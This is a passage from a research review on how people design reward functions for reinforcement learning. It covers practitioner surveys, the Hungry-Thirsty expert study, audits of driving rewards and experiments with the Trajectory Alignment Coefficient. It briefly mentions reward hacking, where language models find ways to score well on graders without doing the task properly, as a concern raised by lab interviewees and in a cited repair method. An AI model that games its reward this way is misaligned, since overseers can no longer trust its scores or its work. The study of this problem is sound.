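Given six tests from three recorded traffic scenes, the algorithm found weights that passed all six, as well as 24 of 30 tests from 15 other scenes. This removed the need to tune the weights by hand, but designers normally have to write the tests. Fischer and colleagues generated theirs automatically from recorded driving, so they didn't measure the work of writing them. They warn that designers can easily write tests that no set of weights will pass. Tests used to set the weights also stop being an independent measure of quality, a problem He and Dragan avoided by keeping their checks out of the reward.

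### Later work on choosing scenes

Later methods also choose scenes for people, but most collect something other than a written reward. In *Environment Design for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, an expert demonstrates the task in each scene. The method picks the scene where the best available plan has the highest expected regret, because reducing uncertainty that never affects behaviour wastes the expert's time.

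Suppose kitchen H has two equally long routes, one past ten vases and the other past ten people. Only the candidate (3, 2) favours the route past the people, so H offers 0.74 bits of information, less than kitchen E. But a wrong choice in H has a regret of 10, so the expected regret of the better route is 0.21 × 10 = 2.1, compared with 0.58 × 0.5 = 0.29 in E. E therefore ranks higher on information gain, and H on expected regret. H seems the better use of a round for a designer who cares about serious failures.

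*Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* (Larian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) proves that even unlimited feedback in one environment can leave the reward ambiguous. In Kitchen A, for example, no feedback can reveal p because neither route passes a person. The paper's algorithm first chooses environments that complement each other, then the feedback to give in them. On grid maps kept out of training, it brought regret to zero, while the same amount of feedback spread at random did not. The teacher was a program with access to the true reward, so the results concern an ideal designer, not a human one.

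*CRED* addresses the problem of rare scenes by searching for informative ones instead of choosing from a random list. It uses the results for scenes it has already evaluated to decide which to try next. Mindermann and colleagues kept the scene the same and changed the question, asking the designer to choose between rewards. *Risk-averse Batch Active Inverse Reward Design* (2023) notes that designers using this method can also set some weights while the others stay fixed. Such questions may be easier to answer, but the designer still can't see a situation that the training environment lacks.

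A person who sees a failure may also not know how to correct it. *Robots That Know What to Ask* (2026) notes that simulations can't reveal whether real users can act on what a robot shows them. Its experiment with a real robot arm compares showing people the robot's current behaviour with explaining which feature the robot has not learned properly. *Asking Smarter Questions* (2026) tests similar explanations with people who choose between trajectories. The experts in 2021 saw only the behaviour and had to work out which of the six weights was responsible.

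*Botender* (2025), which comes from outside robotics, is the closest later test of proposing cases to people who revise a written specification. It generates test cases for communities that write instructions for an AI agent together. Several participants said the cases showed them a wider range of situations that the current instructions handled badly, and people in a field study relied heavily on the cases when revising the instructions.

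## Surveys of practitioners and an observed hour of expert work

The experts in He and Dragan's study had software that proposed scenes to them. Designers usually work without such help, and surveys give some idea of how. Booth and colleagues surveyed 24 practitioners from two universities and the AI research divisions of two large companies. All had designed a reward function within the past year, and 22 (the 92% mentioned earlier) had refined their latest one by trial and error.

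### What practitioners report

Half of the 24 respondents had last designed a reward for a robot. Fifteen had started from a reward function somebody else had written, and 15 had relied on intuition (people could tick several answers). To judge a reward, 18 watched the agent after training and 15 plotted a performance metric, but only two scored example trajectories. More people had changed the reward because learning had stalled (13) than because the agent was exploiting a loophole (seven).

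The 92% figure is a poor measure of effort, because anyone who changes a weight after a disappointing run can answer yes, whether they needed two tries or two hundred.

*Common Challenges of Deep Reinforcement Learning Applications Development* (Morovati, Tambon and colleagues, 2023) reports a larger survey that comes closer to measuring effort. It asked 65 developers about 21 kinds of difficulty in reinforcement learning with neural networks. Difficulties with the reward were the most common, and 86% of the developers had met them. Of those developers, 68% called the difficulty major or critical, and 44% said it took a high level of effort to deal with, while 28% said low. The scale had only three levels, so the answers can't be converted into hours. The researchers had collected 2,531 email addresses from GitHub, a site where programmers share code, so the 65 who replied may not be typical.

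Newer uses of reinforcement learning also involve trial and error. In early 2026, the research group Epoch AI interviewed 18 people at AI labs and at start-ups that build training environments for language models. In these environments, a model might edit a spreadsheet, and a grader scores the result. The interviewees consistently worried about reward hacking, in which a model finds a way to score well without doing the task properly. Preventing it took extensive iteration on the environments and tasks.

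### Published driving rewards

Knox and colleagues reviewed 19 papers on reinforcement learning for self-driving cars and wrote to some of the research teams. Eight teams described how they had designed their rewards. All eight had written a weighted sum and then adjusted the weights or features by hand until the car drove satisfactorily. Booth and colleagues later cited this as a finding about all 19 papers, but it covers only eight.

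In their review, Knox and colleagues also tested whether the published rewards ranked outcomes sensibly. For example, if a reward gives 1 point per kilometre and deducts 3 for a crash, a car that crashes halfway through a ten-kilometre trip earns 5 − 3 = 2 points, while a car that stays parked earns 0. They could do this calculation for nine of the published rewards, and seven of those also scored a crash above staying parked.

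A reward can rank these two outcomes correctly and still tolerate too many crashes. If the penalty in the example is 100, a completed trip earns 10 points and a crash costs 95 overall. Driving then breaks even with staying parked at 9.5 completed trips per crash, or one crash every 100 kilometres. None of the nine published rewards required safer driving than Knox and colleagues' rough estimate for drunk 16- and 17-year-olds in the United States. The strictest would have accepted about 2,000 times as many crashes as that. (One of the nine came from a racing game, where real-world safety is the wrong standard.)

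Tuning by eye can easily miss such faults, because a car that has learned not to crash looks the same whether the penalty for a crash is 3 points or 3,000. *A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) found that driving rewards still often had inadequately formulated goals and ignored the driving context, and it proposed a framework for validating them.

Knox and colleagues object to trial and error for a more basic reason. A reward function is supposed to state the problem, and designers who adjust it until their algorithm does well are changing the problem to suit one solution. The tuned reward may work badly with another algorithm or a longer training run, and any comparison of algorithms will favour the one used during tuning. Knox and colleagues make exceptions for tuning extra rewards that are kept separate from the true reward and used only to speed up learning,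 and for revising the reward when designers learn something about what they want from the agent's behaviour. In 2021, they knew of no research on how trial and error affects the finished reward.

### Thirty observed sessions

In 2023, Booth, Knox and others watched 30 people work for an hour each on Hungry-Thirsty, the grid world described earlier. The agent's goal is to be hungry for as few of the 200 steps as possible. It counts as hungry unless it has just eaten, it can't eat while thirsty, and walls block some of its moves.

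A reward function for this task consists of four numbers, one for each combination of hunger and thirst. The table shows the numbers that copy the goal directly, next to the reward that participant P25 submitted.

| State of the agent | Goal copied directly | P25's reward |
|---|---|---|
| Hungry and thirsty | 0 | −1 |
| Hungry, not thirsty | 0 | 0.3 |
| Not hungry, thirsty | 1 | −0.35 |
| Neither | 1 | 1 |

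The participants were 17 PhD students, seven advanced undergraduates, five master's students and one postdoctoral researcher from four US research universities. To qualify as an expert, a person needed to have done research on reinforcement learning, used it in research, or passed a course that covered it in depth. Each participant received $40.

Participants also chose the learning algorithm and its settings, including the discount factor γ, which makes later rewards count for less. After each training run, they could watch the agent and see plots of the task metric and their own reward, along with a map of where the agent had spent its time. They talked aloud while an experimenter took notes. After 55 minutes, they submitted their best combination of reward, algorithm and settings, with a $10 bonus for those whose agents finished in the top ten.

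On average, people tried 4.1 different rewards, and only two people used only one. The number of rewards a person tried depends partly on how long training takes. On the researchers' own computer, a full run took about three minutes with DDQN, seven with PPO and eight and a half with A2C, all of which are neural-network algorithms. A person who did nothing else for 55 minutes could fit in 17 full runs with DDQN or six with A2C, though participants could stop a run early.

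The software also moved the food and water to new corners for every run, so an agent with a better reward could still do worse than the previous one because its food was farther away. With so few runs, it would have been hard to tell whether a change in performance came from the reward or from the location of the food and water.

### Checking the rewards without training

To tell bad rewards from bad training, Booth and colleagues used value iteration, a method that calculates the best policy from the rules of the environment instead of learning it from experience. The method gives every state s a value V(s), which starts as a guess, and repeatedly updates it:

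V(s) ← the largest value, over all actions, of E[R(s, a, s′) + γV(s′)]

E is the average over possible next states s′. Each update sets a state's value to the highest sum of immediate reward and discounted next-state value that any available action gives. The updates continue until the values hardly change, and the best policy is then to take the highest-scoring action in each state.

The researchers used value iteration to compute one policy with the goal itself as the reward and another with the participant's reward and γ. They ran both policies for 100 episodes and compared the average number of steps the agent spent not hungry. They counted the reward as valid for that layout if the averages matched. Value iteration stops with a small error remaining, so a borderline reward could be misclassified, but the result does not depend on chance in training.

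There are 12 possible layouts of food and water. The researchers report the results for the nearest and farthest placements.

| Grid | Participants | Nearest / farthest distance | Valid when nearest | Valid when farthest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 × 6 | 12 | 5 / 16 steps | 10 | 4 |
| 4 × 4 | 18 | 3 / 9 steps | 15 | 10 |
| Both | 30 | | 25 (83%) | 14 (47%) |

More than half of the participants therefore submitted a reward whose best policy was wrong in the hardest layouts, although the instructions stated the goal and four numbers were enough to express it. In these layouts, which make up a third of the total, food and water are in opposite corners. Someone who trains four agents has about a 20% chance of never seeing one.

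### Why P25's agent stays at the water

P25 reasoned that the best state is to be neither hungry nor thirsty, that the worst is to be both, and that having no thirst is better than having no hunger. According to Booth and colleagues, the best policy under P25's reward is to stay at the water and drink forever, even though the reasoning sounds sensible as a ranking of moments.

A rough calculation shows why. An agent at the water is always hungry. It has a 10% chance of becoming thirsty at each step, and its next drink cures the thirst. Over time, it spends ten steps without thirst for each step with thirst, so its average reward per step is

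(10 × 0.3 − 1 × 1) / 11 ≈ 0.18

Now suppose the food is nine steps away, the greatest distance on the small grid. The agent walks there at 0.3 per step and eats for ten steps on average before it gets thirsty, earning 1 each time. It then walks back hungry and thirsty at −1 per step:

(9 × 0.3 + 10 × 1 − 9 × 1) / 28 ≈ 0.13

This estimate is generous because it assumes the agent never gets thirsty on the way to the food. The agent has only a 0.9⁹, or 39%, chance of arriving without getting thirsty, and otherwise it has to turn back without eating. These wasted trips bring the average below zero, so the agent does much better by staying at the water.

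If the food is only three steps away, the generous estimate rises to (3 × 0.3 + 10 × 1 − 3 × 1) / 16 ≈ 0.49. Wasted trips are also much rarer, and leaving the water becomes the better choice. A designer who trained in that layout could see the agent eat well and have no reason to suspect the reward.

Changing the 0.3 to 0 would not have been enough to fix the reward for the long route. The agent would still lose 1 point for every thirsty step on the walk back, and it would lose less by staying near the water. Another participant, P5, noticed a similar problem during the session and concluded that the penalty for being hungry and thirsty was too large, because the agent would incur it on the way back to the water.

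### Rating states one by one

P25's approach was typical. Booth and colleagues split the transcripts into 990 short summaries and grouped these into themes. They found that 83% of the participants set rewards by asking how good each state was compared with the others. Only 30% mentioned how rewards add up over time or how often the agent would visit a state.

Booth and colleagues consider rating states one by one the main cause of the invalid rewards. The calculation for P25 makes that plausible, because the result depends on a long stay at 0.3 per step, which nobody can see by looking at the four numbers separately. However, 25 people rated states this way and 14 submitted a reward that was valid in the hardest layout, so at least nine did both. The method is risky, but it often works. The researchers don't report whether people who mentioned accumulation were more likely to submit valid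 rewards, which would have been the most direct test of their explanation.

Knowing about the problem did not always prevent it. P23 said aloud that a positive reward for being hungry but not thirsty could make the agent collect points at the water instead of looking for food, yet submitted a reward function that gave 0.5 for exactly that state. This function was valid when the food was nearby but not when it was in the opposite corner.

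The task may also have encouraged the habit, because the software required a number for each state, and comparing states was the obvious way to start. A designer who has to set weights on trip time and passenger comfort may think more about totals. But Booth and colleagues cite a 2015 study by Knox and Stone in which non-experts also largely ignored accumulation when giving feedback to a learning agent.

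### Shaping that the task did not need

All but one of the participants (97%) shaped their reward by adding something to the goal to guide the agent, such as points for not being thirsty. This guidance wasn't necessary, because every available algorithm could learn from the rewards 0, 0, 1 and 1.

Participants had good reason to expect otherwise. On many tasks, an agent that gets no reward until it succeeds may rarely succeed by accident, so it has nothing to learn from. In the survey, 15 of the 24 practitioners had shaped their latest reward, and Knox and colleagues found shaping in 13 of the 19 driving papers. The people in the observed sessions seem to have used shaping as a familiar remedy without first testing whether rewarding only the goal worked, which would have taken one training run.

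Their shaping often did not even speed up learning. Booth and colleagues later compared 107 rewards that participants had tried at some point and that were valid in the easy layouts. With two of the three neural-network algorithms, PPO and A2C, the plain goal gave the best result.

### The same reward with other learning settings

The comparison belonged to a larger set of computer experiments on whether a good reward stays good when the learning method changes. The largest used 5,196 rewards, with each of the four numbers chosen from nine values between −1 and 1. The researchers meant to exclude rewards that obviously favoured staying at the water. (The exclusion rule they give would leave only 3,996, so they must have applied a looser one.)

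For each reward, they trained ten agents with Q-learning, a simple algorithm that keeps a table of how much reward to expect from each action in each state. They counted the steps without hunger over all 2,000 training episodes, then repeated the procedure with a different γ or learning rate (how much each new experience changes the table). They ranked the rewards under each setting and used Kendall's tau to measure how well the rankings agreed.

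Tau is the share of pairs of rewards that two settings put in the same order, minus the share they put in opposite orders. A tau of 1 means the rankings are identical, and 0 means one ranking does not help predict the other. The last column below converts tau into the share of pairs in the same order, ignoring ties.

| Settings compared | Rewards | Tau | Pairs in the same order |
|---|---|---|---|
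| γ = 0.99 and γ = 0.8 | 5,196 | 0.07 | 53.5% |
| γ = 0.99 and γ = 0.5 | 5,196 | 0.04 | 52% |
| γ = 0.8 and γ = 0.5 | 5,196 | 0.12 | 56% |
| Learning rates 0.25 and 0.05 | 5,196 | 0.11 | 55.5% |
| PPO and A2C | 107 | 0.25 | 62.5% |
| PPO and Q-learning | 107 | 0.13 | 56.5% |
| A2C and DDQN | 107 | −0.01 | 49.5% |
| PPO and DDQN | 107 | −0.04 | 48% |
| DDQN and Q-learning | 107 | −0.06 | 47% |
| A2C and Q-learning | 107 | −0.08 | 46% |

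This table gives almost no reason to expect that a reward that beats another with DDQN will also beat it with A2C. With 107 rewards, each tau has a margin of error of about ±0.13, so the rows near zero are consistent with weak agreement but not with strong agreement.

Some individual differences were very large. The reward −1, −1, −1, 0.1 kept the agent fed for about six steps per episode with γ = 0.99 and 47 steps with γ = 0.8. These figures come from 1,000 further training runs, so luck can't explain the difference.

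Chance also lowers tau, so it is harder to say how common such differences are. Averages over ten training runs are noisy, and even two rankings from the same settings would disagree somewhat. Booth and colleagues don't report that comparison as a baseline. The noise can be considerable. One reward scored 232,055 with DDQN and 107 with A2C over 5,000 episodes. The researchers had picked it out because the gap was so wide. When they ran it another 30 times, the averages were about 139,000 and 15,000, which is still a real difference but about half the original one.

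Changing γ can also change which behavior is best, as well as how the agent learns. With γ = 0.5, a reward nine steps away counts for about a five-hundredth of an immediate one, so a trip to distant food may not be worth making even for a perfect learner. The comparison of learning rates avoids this problem, and its tau was still only 0.11.

One reward held up much better than you would expect from the table. With γ = 0.99, the winner among the 5,196 was −0.05, −0.05, 0.5, 0.5. It ignores thirst and gives 0.55 more for every step without hunger, so it is the plain goal on a different scale. In the retests of 1,000 runs, it did about as well as the supposed winner for γ = 0.5 and better than the supposed winner for γ = 0.8. It lost clearly at the higher learning rate, where the agent was fed for about 27 steps per episode, against 38 with the winner at that rate. Booth and colleagues don't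 draw attention to this result, but it suggests that a reward close to the real goal may be less sensitive to the learning method than a heavily tuned one.

A score from one algorithm therefore reflects both the reward and the algorithm. Two designers could swap ranks if the researchers trained their agents with PPO instead of DDQN. Value iteration avoids this problem, but it is practical only when the environment is small enough. Otherwise, researchers have to train with several algorithms and settings, as Muslimani and colleagues did.

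The same problem affects research on algorithms. If a team tunes a reward for its new algorithm and performance drops when it removes one component, the component may be useful, or the reward may fit the complete version better. Booth and colleagues recommend writing two rewards, one that defines the problem and is used for every comparison, and another that designers can adjust freely to help a particular algorithm learn.

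### Overfitting during the sessions

Booth and colleagues call a reward overfit when it beats an alternative in the settings where the designer tuned it but loses to that alternative over a wider range of settings. If M₁ is the average task metric in the designer's settings and M the average over the wider range, reward r₁ is overfit when some other reward r₂ satisfies

M₁(r₁) > M₁(r₂) and M(r₁) < M(r₂)

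The researchers retrained every reward that each participant had tried in the sessions, using standard versions of DDQN, PPO and A2C. They counted a participant as having overfit if any discarded reward beat the submitted one by at least 20,000 fed steps over 5,000 episodes with at least one of the three algorithms. Of the 22 people who had tried several rewards and submitted one that was valid in the easy layouts, 15 (68%) had overfit by this measure.

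P20 tried the reward values −0.1, 0.1, −0.1, 1, which kept a DDQN agent fed for about 28 steps per episode, but submitted −5, 15, 5, 100, which kept it fed for only 0.2. The submitted values are close to 100 times the earlier ones. Multiplying a reward by 100 doesn't change which policy is best, but it can greatly affect how a neural network learns. Another participant, P25, had heard that the scale of a reward matters.

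68% is probably too high an estimate of overfitting. A difference of 20,000 is only four steps per episode, and the averages again came from ten runs. A participant who had tried four rewards faced nine comparisons (three discarded rewards with each of three algorithms), and losing any one counted as overfitting. The researchers also left out each participant's own algorithm and settings, so they tested only the second half of the definition, and a participant who had merely picked a poor reward would also have counted as overfitting.

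An alternative measure in the paper's appendix averages results over the three algorithms before comparing rewards, so a single lucky result matters less. It classes 11 of 24 people (46%) as having overfit. This seems the better estimate, though it has the same problem with the participants' own settings.

Overfitting was also a reasonable response to the instructions. The bonus depended on how well an agent performed with the participant's own algorithm and settings, so participants gained nothing from writing a reward that also worked with other algorithms or settings. Booth (2024), in *Building Blocks for Human-AI Alignment*, sums up the finding as experts writing rewards for a particular algorithm. That description is fair, but the practice is a mistake only when somebody reuses the reward with a different algorithm or settings.

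### How far the results apply

The validity result is the more robust of the two because it doesn't depend on training runs or a threshold. But it comes from only 30 people, and the 95% confidence interval for the 47% runs from about 28% to 66%. The figure also combines two versions of the task. After 12 participants had struggled with the larger grid, the researchers switched to a smaller one, and the share of valid rewards in the hardest layout rose from 33% to 56%. That difference could easily be chance, but using one grid throughout might have produced a noticeably different total.

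Nearly all the participants were students, and some may have qualified through a single course. Engineers who design rewards for a living may do better, and they usually have more than an hour. With another afternoon, some participants would probably have noticed an agent that never left the water. The study also can't show how long a valid reward takes to write, because the time was fixed at an hour.

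In other ways the task was easier than real work. Practitioners had four numbers to set, with no features to find and no conflicting wishes to reconcile. Muslimani and colleagues later used a version of the task to test a tool that gives designers feedback, partly because practitioners were known to struggle with it. Nobody has observed experts for a comparable hour as they write rewards for a robot or a car, and repeating the study in those settings would be difficult. Booth and colleagues acknowledge that their method doesn't readily carry over to tasks for which nobody can write down a metric.

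## Experiments that give designers feedback on their rewards

The participants in the observed sessions had to train an agent before they could learn anything about a reward. In 2025, Muslimani and colleagues proposed a score for rewards, which a computer can calculate quickly once someone has ranked a few example trajectories. They tested it with 11 practitioners who chose between ready-made rewards. In 2026, a second experiment had 11 practitioners tune a reward themselves.

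### The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient

The method starts from a set of trajectories and a person's opinion of which ones are better. The computer adds up what each trajectory would earn under the designer's reward, then checks pair by pair whether the reward and the person agree. The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient is

σ = (P − Q) / √((P + Q + X₀)(P + Q + Y₀))

P is the number of pairs that have the same order under the reward and in the person's ranking, and Q is the number that have opposite orders. X₀ is the number of pairs tied only under the reward, and Y₀ is the number tied only in the person's ranking. The formula is Kendall's tau-b, a version of the tau in the previous section that adjusts for ties. It gives 1 for perfect agreement and −1 for exactly opposite rankings.

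Muslimani and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car. One of the four outcomes is a gamble with a 90% chance of a safe trip (reward 10) and a 10% chance of a crash (reward −50), so its expected reward is 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 50 = 4.

| Outcome | Reward | Rank under the reward | Rank for a person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe trip | 10 | 1 | 1 |
| Gamble | 4 | 2 | 3 |
| Car stays parked | 0 | 3 | 2 |
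| Crash | −50 | 4 | 4 |

Four outcomes make six pairs. Only the gamble and the parked car are in the wrong order, so the score is (5 − 1) / 6 = 0.67.

A crash penalty above 90 would make the gamble worse than staying parked and raise the score to 1. At exactly 90, the two options tie and the score is 5 / √(6 × 5) = 0.91. For any smaller penalty, the score stays at 0.67. The score changes in jumps, as the robot's route did in the two kitchens, so a designer who doubles the penalty from 40 to 80 will see no improvement.

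Regret and distances such as EPIC require the true reward, but this score requires only a ranking of trips, and people can often rank trips they can't put numbers on. It also requires no training run, so it doesn't depend on the learning algorithm. For example, P25's reward gave more for staying at the water than for fetching distant food. Anyone who wants the agent fed will rank fetching the food higher, so P25 could have found the mistake before training.

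A high score doesn't guarantee good behaviour, however. Twelve trajectories make 66 pairs. If a reward swaps the best two trajectories and orders every other pair correctly, it scores 64/66 = 0.97, but the agent may learn the wrong one. If another reward puts the best trajectory first and the other 11 in random order, it scores about 0.17 on average, although a fully trained agent might behave perfectly. Muslimani and colleagues count this sensitivity to lower ranks as an advantage, because an agent that learns while in use spends a long time behaving imperfectly. It is less useful to a designer who cares only about the finished policy.

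### Changes that don't affect the score

Multiplying a reward by a positive number doesn't change how it ranks trajectories, so the score stays the same. Potential shaping doesn't change the score either if all the trajectories start in the same state, because it then subtracts the same amount, the potential the designer assigned to that state, from every trajectory's total reward.

Muslimani and colleagues prove that shaping can always reverse the order of two trips with different starting points. Suppose the trips earn 10 and 8, and the designer gives the first trip's starting point a value of 5 and the second's a value of 0. After shaping, the trips earn 5 and 8.

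Their proofs assume infinite trajectories, but real examples are finite. After 200 steps with γ = 0.99, about 13% of the final state's value remains in the total, so the score can change slightly. Adding a constant to every step's reward matters more when episodes have different lengths. An extra 0.1 per step adds 100 points to the score of a lander that hovers for 1,000 steps, but only 10 to that of one that crashes after 100 (ignoring discounting).

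The researchers took all their Hungry-Thirsty trajectories from one layout, with food and water in adjacent corners, to keep the start fixed. But a ranking from that layout alone would probably have missed the mistake in P25's reward, because the reward puts fetching food first when the food is that close.

The number of trajectories also matters. The researchers scored 54 rewards on small samples of trajectories and on a set of 1,200, then compared the resulting rankings. With 12 trajectories, the average Kendall's tau was 0.83, which means that about one pair of rewards in 12 was ranked differently. With 25 trajectories, tau rose to 0.93. But a person needs about 85 comparisons to sort 25 trajectories, versus about 30 to sort 12.

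### Choosing between two rewards

In the 2025 study, participants first learned the rules of Hungry-Thirsty, played it themselves and watched clips of the 12 ranked trajectories. They then saw two rewards at a time and picked the one that better matched the ranking. Each participant made four choices under each of three conditions. In the first they saw only the rewards, in the second they also saw each reward's score, and in the third they also saw a plot of where the two rankings differed, along with the score. They could look at the ranked clips throughout.

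| Average per person | Rewards only | With the score | With score and plot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workload, from 1 to 7 | 3.19 | 1.96 (p = .003) | 1.83 (p = .02) |
| Better reward chosen | 65% | 93% (p = .01) | 95% (p = .006) |
| Time in seconds | 661 | 334 (p = .04) | 393 (p = .07) |

The p-values compare each condition with the first. Correcting for two comparisons lowers the usual threshold to .025, so the time saved isn't statistically significant. Six of the 11 participants took longer without the score and still made worse choices. Three others made no mistakes without the score and took less time than they did with both the score and the plot.

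The workload result calls for slight caution because Muslimani and colleagues don't say whether the overall figure includes one of the questions they added to NASA-TLX, which asked how helpful the feedback was. If it does, the first condition was at a disadvantage.

The choices were also easier than a reader might assume from the 65% figure. In 11 of the 12 pairs, agents trained on the better reward were fed for 30 to 52 of the 200 steps on average, and agents trained on the other for fewer than two. In all 11, only the worse reward gave points for being hungry but not thirsty, which encourages the agent to stay at the water. A participant who noticed this could have picked correctly in all 11. Eight of the pairs also included one of the same two bad rewards, so a participant could recognise one from an earlier round. The study therefore shows that the score helps people to reject a hopeless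 reward. The twelfth pair, in which the agents were fed for 39 and 31 steps, was closer to the decisions that designers face late in tuning.

The task metric determined both the "expert" ranking and which reward counted as better, so participants who saw the score had information based on the same metric used to judge their choices. It would help to know how often the higher-scoring reward was the better one, because a participant who always picked the higher score would have been right that often.

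### Tuning a moon lander

*The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts* removed several of these limits in 2026. Its participants set eight weights from scratch for Lunar Lander, a simulation in which a craft must land between two flags. The weights were for changes in distance to the pad, speed, tilt and leg contact, for use of the side and main engines, for crashing, and for landing safely. One of the researchers watched 148 pairs of clips and picked the better clip in each, without seeing any numbers. Participants watched 15 of these pairs.

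Each participant worked under only one condition. The five people in the control group could see the reward their current weights gave each trajectory in a pair, so they could check whether the preferred one got the higher reward. The other six saw the same figures and the score, all updated after each change. Nobody trained an agent during the session. Afterwards, the researchers trained agents on each final reward and recorded 125 landing attempts. The table lists all 11 participants by their final score.

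| Final score | Score shown? | Landings on the pad | Revisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.81 | yes | 99% | 89 |
| 0.76 | yes | 100% | 80 |
| 0.75 | yes | 60% | 19 |
| 0.73 | yes | 17% | 55 |
| 0.68 | no | 0% | 8 |
| 0.64 | no | 99% | 86 |
| 0.62 | yes | 100% | 5 |
| 0.61 | no | 0% | 21 |
| 0.42 | yes | 0% | 16 |
| 0.41 | no | 0% | 54 |
| 0.24 | no | 0% | 79 |

The average success rate was 63% with the score and 20% without it (p = .042). Average workload was about 30% lower with the score (2.81 compared with 4.07, p = .018). People with the score made an average of 44 revisions and those without it made 50, a small difference given that individuals made between 5 and 89.

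The success result is fragile. The test was one-sided (it checked only for an improvement), and a two-sided test would give a p of about .08. The control group's 20% comes entirely from one person. The group with the score also rated its own experience of reward design higher, at 5.8 out of 7 against 5.0. The researchers dismiss this difference because its p is .79, but that figure comes from a one-sided test in the wrong direction. Testing in the other direction gives a p of .21, which, with 11 people, neither shows a real difference nor rules one out.

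### Designing a reward or raising a number

Someone who sees a score after every change can keep whatever raises it and undo the rest, without thinking about landers. Participants never saw a trained agent, so the success rates show that the benefit went beyond the displayed score, but they don't show how participants found their weights. A record of the score after each revision would have helped distinguish trial and error from a few deliberate changes.

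The three lowest-scoring rewards each have a term with a suspicious sign. Two gave the lander points for moving away from the pad, and the third gave it 20 points for crashing. The first two look like mistakes, since the weight on distance had to be negative to reward getting closer. The third may have been an attempt to match the expert, who preferred a quick crash to a long hover that would end in a crash anyway. One of the three designers could see the score and still finished at 0.42, so seeing a low score isn't enough to know what to fix.

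Among rewards that scored between 0.61 and 0.73, the score barely predicted whether the agent would land. The reward that scored 0.73 gave 1,000 points for a safe landing and nothing for anything else, which captures the goal well but gives an untrained lander almost no guidance. The coefficient measures whether a reward ranks outcomes correctly, not how easily an agent can learn from it. Designers need both, and so far they can test the second only by training an agent.

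Ma, Subramanian and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Reward Design for Gran Turismo*, used the coefficient to discard unpromising rewards for a racing game before training. They then checked how often the higher-scoring of two rewards had produced the driving that a vision-language model preferred. The coefficient needed about 100 labelled pairs to do comfortably better than guessing, even though the labels used for scoring were among the 400 it had to predict, which should have made the task easier. Their search had collected at most 40 labels, and they conclude that filtering with the coefficient probably contributed little to it.

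The same paper gives an idea of what counts as a high score. Ten people who knew the game agreed with one another on 78.5% of pairs, so a reward that matched one person's opinions perfectly would score only about 0.57 against another's. Every score in the Lunar Lander study measures agreement with a single researcher, so using a second judge might have changed the order of the table.

### The unpaid cost of the labels

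An expert has to rank the trajectories before the tool can produce a score, and neither study counted that time as part of using the tool. In both studies, participants without the score could also see the expert's opinions, so the comparisons measure what a designer gains from having the computer calculate the score. One participant in the 2025 study made nearly the same point, saying that the information was all in the trajectories but was tedious to work through on paper. A comparison with designers who have no ranking would need to include the expert's time.

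In 2025, the score saved 327 seconds over four choices, or about 82 seconds per choice. If ranking the 12 trajectories takes an expert 15 minutes, the tool would start to save time after roughly 11 choices. It would therefore save time for a team that compares dozens of rewards for one task, but add time for someone who needs a single decision.

The time needed to compare the 148 pairs in the second study depends on the clips. *Interactive Groupwise Comparison for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) cites an experiment that gathered 900 comparisons in less than an hour, or at most four seconds each. At that speed, 148 pairs take under ten minutes. At 30 seconds each, which seems more realistic for watching two landings and deciding, they take 74 minutes. People with the score made about six fewer revisions than people without it, which would hardly save enough time to make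 up for either. The reasons to use the tool in Lunar Lander are therefore better rewards and less frustration.

Some methods reduce the effort needed for each label. In *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error* (Kharyal, Muslimani and Taylor, 2026), people rated one trajectory at a time and reported a low workload. Any two trajectories with different ratings form a labelled pair. For a simulated robot arm, about 159 ratings per person gave an average of 9,900 pairs. These are much less informative than 9,900 separate judgements, because one careless rating affects up to 158 pairs.

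*Interactive Groupwise Comparison for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* tested a tool that lets people pick groups of similar movements from a circular map and compare the groups. Ten users of reinforcement learning spent 21 minutes with this tool and 21 minutes comparing single pairs. They produced 86.7% more labels with groups, and 10.8% of those labels were wrong, compared with 12.8% for pairs. Agents trained on the group labels earned an average reward of 1,043, compared with 648 for pairs, but with only ten participants the difference was not significant. Participants found the map harder to use, and one called it more mentally demanding, so the extra effort may offset part of the time saved.

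A model can also do the labelling. The model Ma and colleagues used agreed with people on 74.1% of pairs, not far below the 78.5% on which people agreed with each other. Using a model removes most of the human time, but the designer then tunes the reward to the model's preferences and has to check that these match the designer's own.

### Learning the weights from the same labels

After watching people make dozens of revisions, the researchers behind *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts* asked whether a program could raise the score instead. The coefficient is awkward to optimise because it changes in jumps, so they replaced each jump with a smooth curve. Their Soft-TAC is the average over all pairs of

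y × tanh(α(G₁ − G₂))

where G₁ and G₂ are the total rewards of the two trajectories, and y is 1 if the person prefers the first and −1 otherwise. The function tanh rises smoothly from −1 to 1, and a larger α makes it steeper. Trained on the same 148 labels, Soft-TAC produced rewards whose agents landed on the pad 70% of the time. The standard method for learning from comparisons, called cross-entropy, reached 50%, which is not significantly different. Soft-TAC did about as well as the people who saw the score and better than those who didn't (p = .04).

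The curve is nearly flat when the reward ranks a pair wrongly by a wide margin, so such pairs hardly affect the weights. This limits the harm from mislabelled pairs, but it can also leave a bad reward uncorrected. In the driving example, the reward scores the gamble 4 points above the parked car when it should score it below. With α = 1, the cross-entropy gradient for that pair is more than 700 times as large as Soft-TAC's. In Gran Turismo, ignoring such pairs helped. Soft-TAC gave progress along the track a weight of 7.0, compared with 0.5 for cross-entropy, and its cars lapped about seven seconds faster.

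If a program does as well as a person who is given the score, tuning by hand looks like a slow way to use the labels. But the program also had the eight features, which somebody had to design. Agents trained on Lunar Lander's standard reward landed every time, so good weights existed, but 148 labels were not enough to find them reliably.

Better-chosen questions might find the right weights with fewer labels. Shi and Knox build each comparison so that either answer rules out about half of the weights still possible. With eight weights, there are seven ratios to determine. Narrowing each ratio to a hundredth of its range would take about 47 comparisons if every answer ruled out exactly half, which is a third of the number of labels in the Lunar Lander study. But their method treats every answer as correct, so one mistake can permanently exclude the right weights. They have not reported a test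 with designers.

*Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* presents a method that corrects the designer's reward instead of replacing it. In tests, the method needed far fewer labels than learning a reward from scratch. The labels came from a simulation, so the human effort required is still unknown.

### Tools for finding the fault

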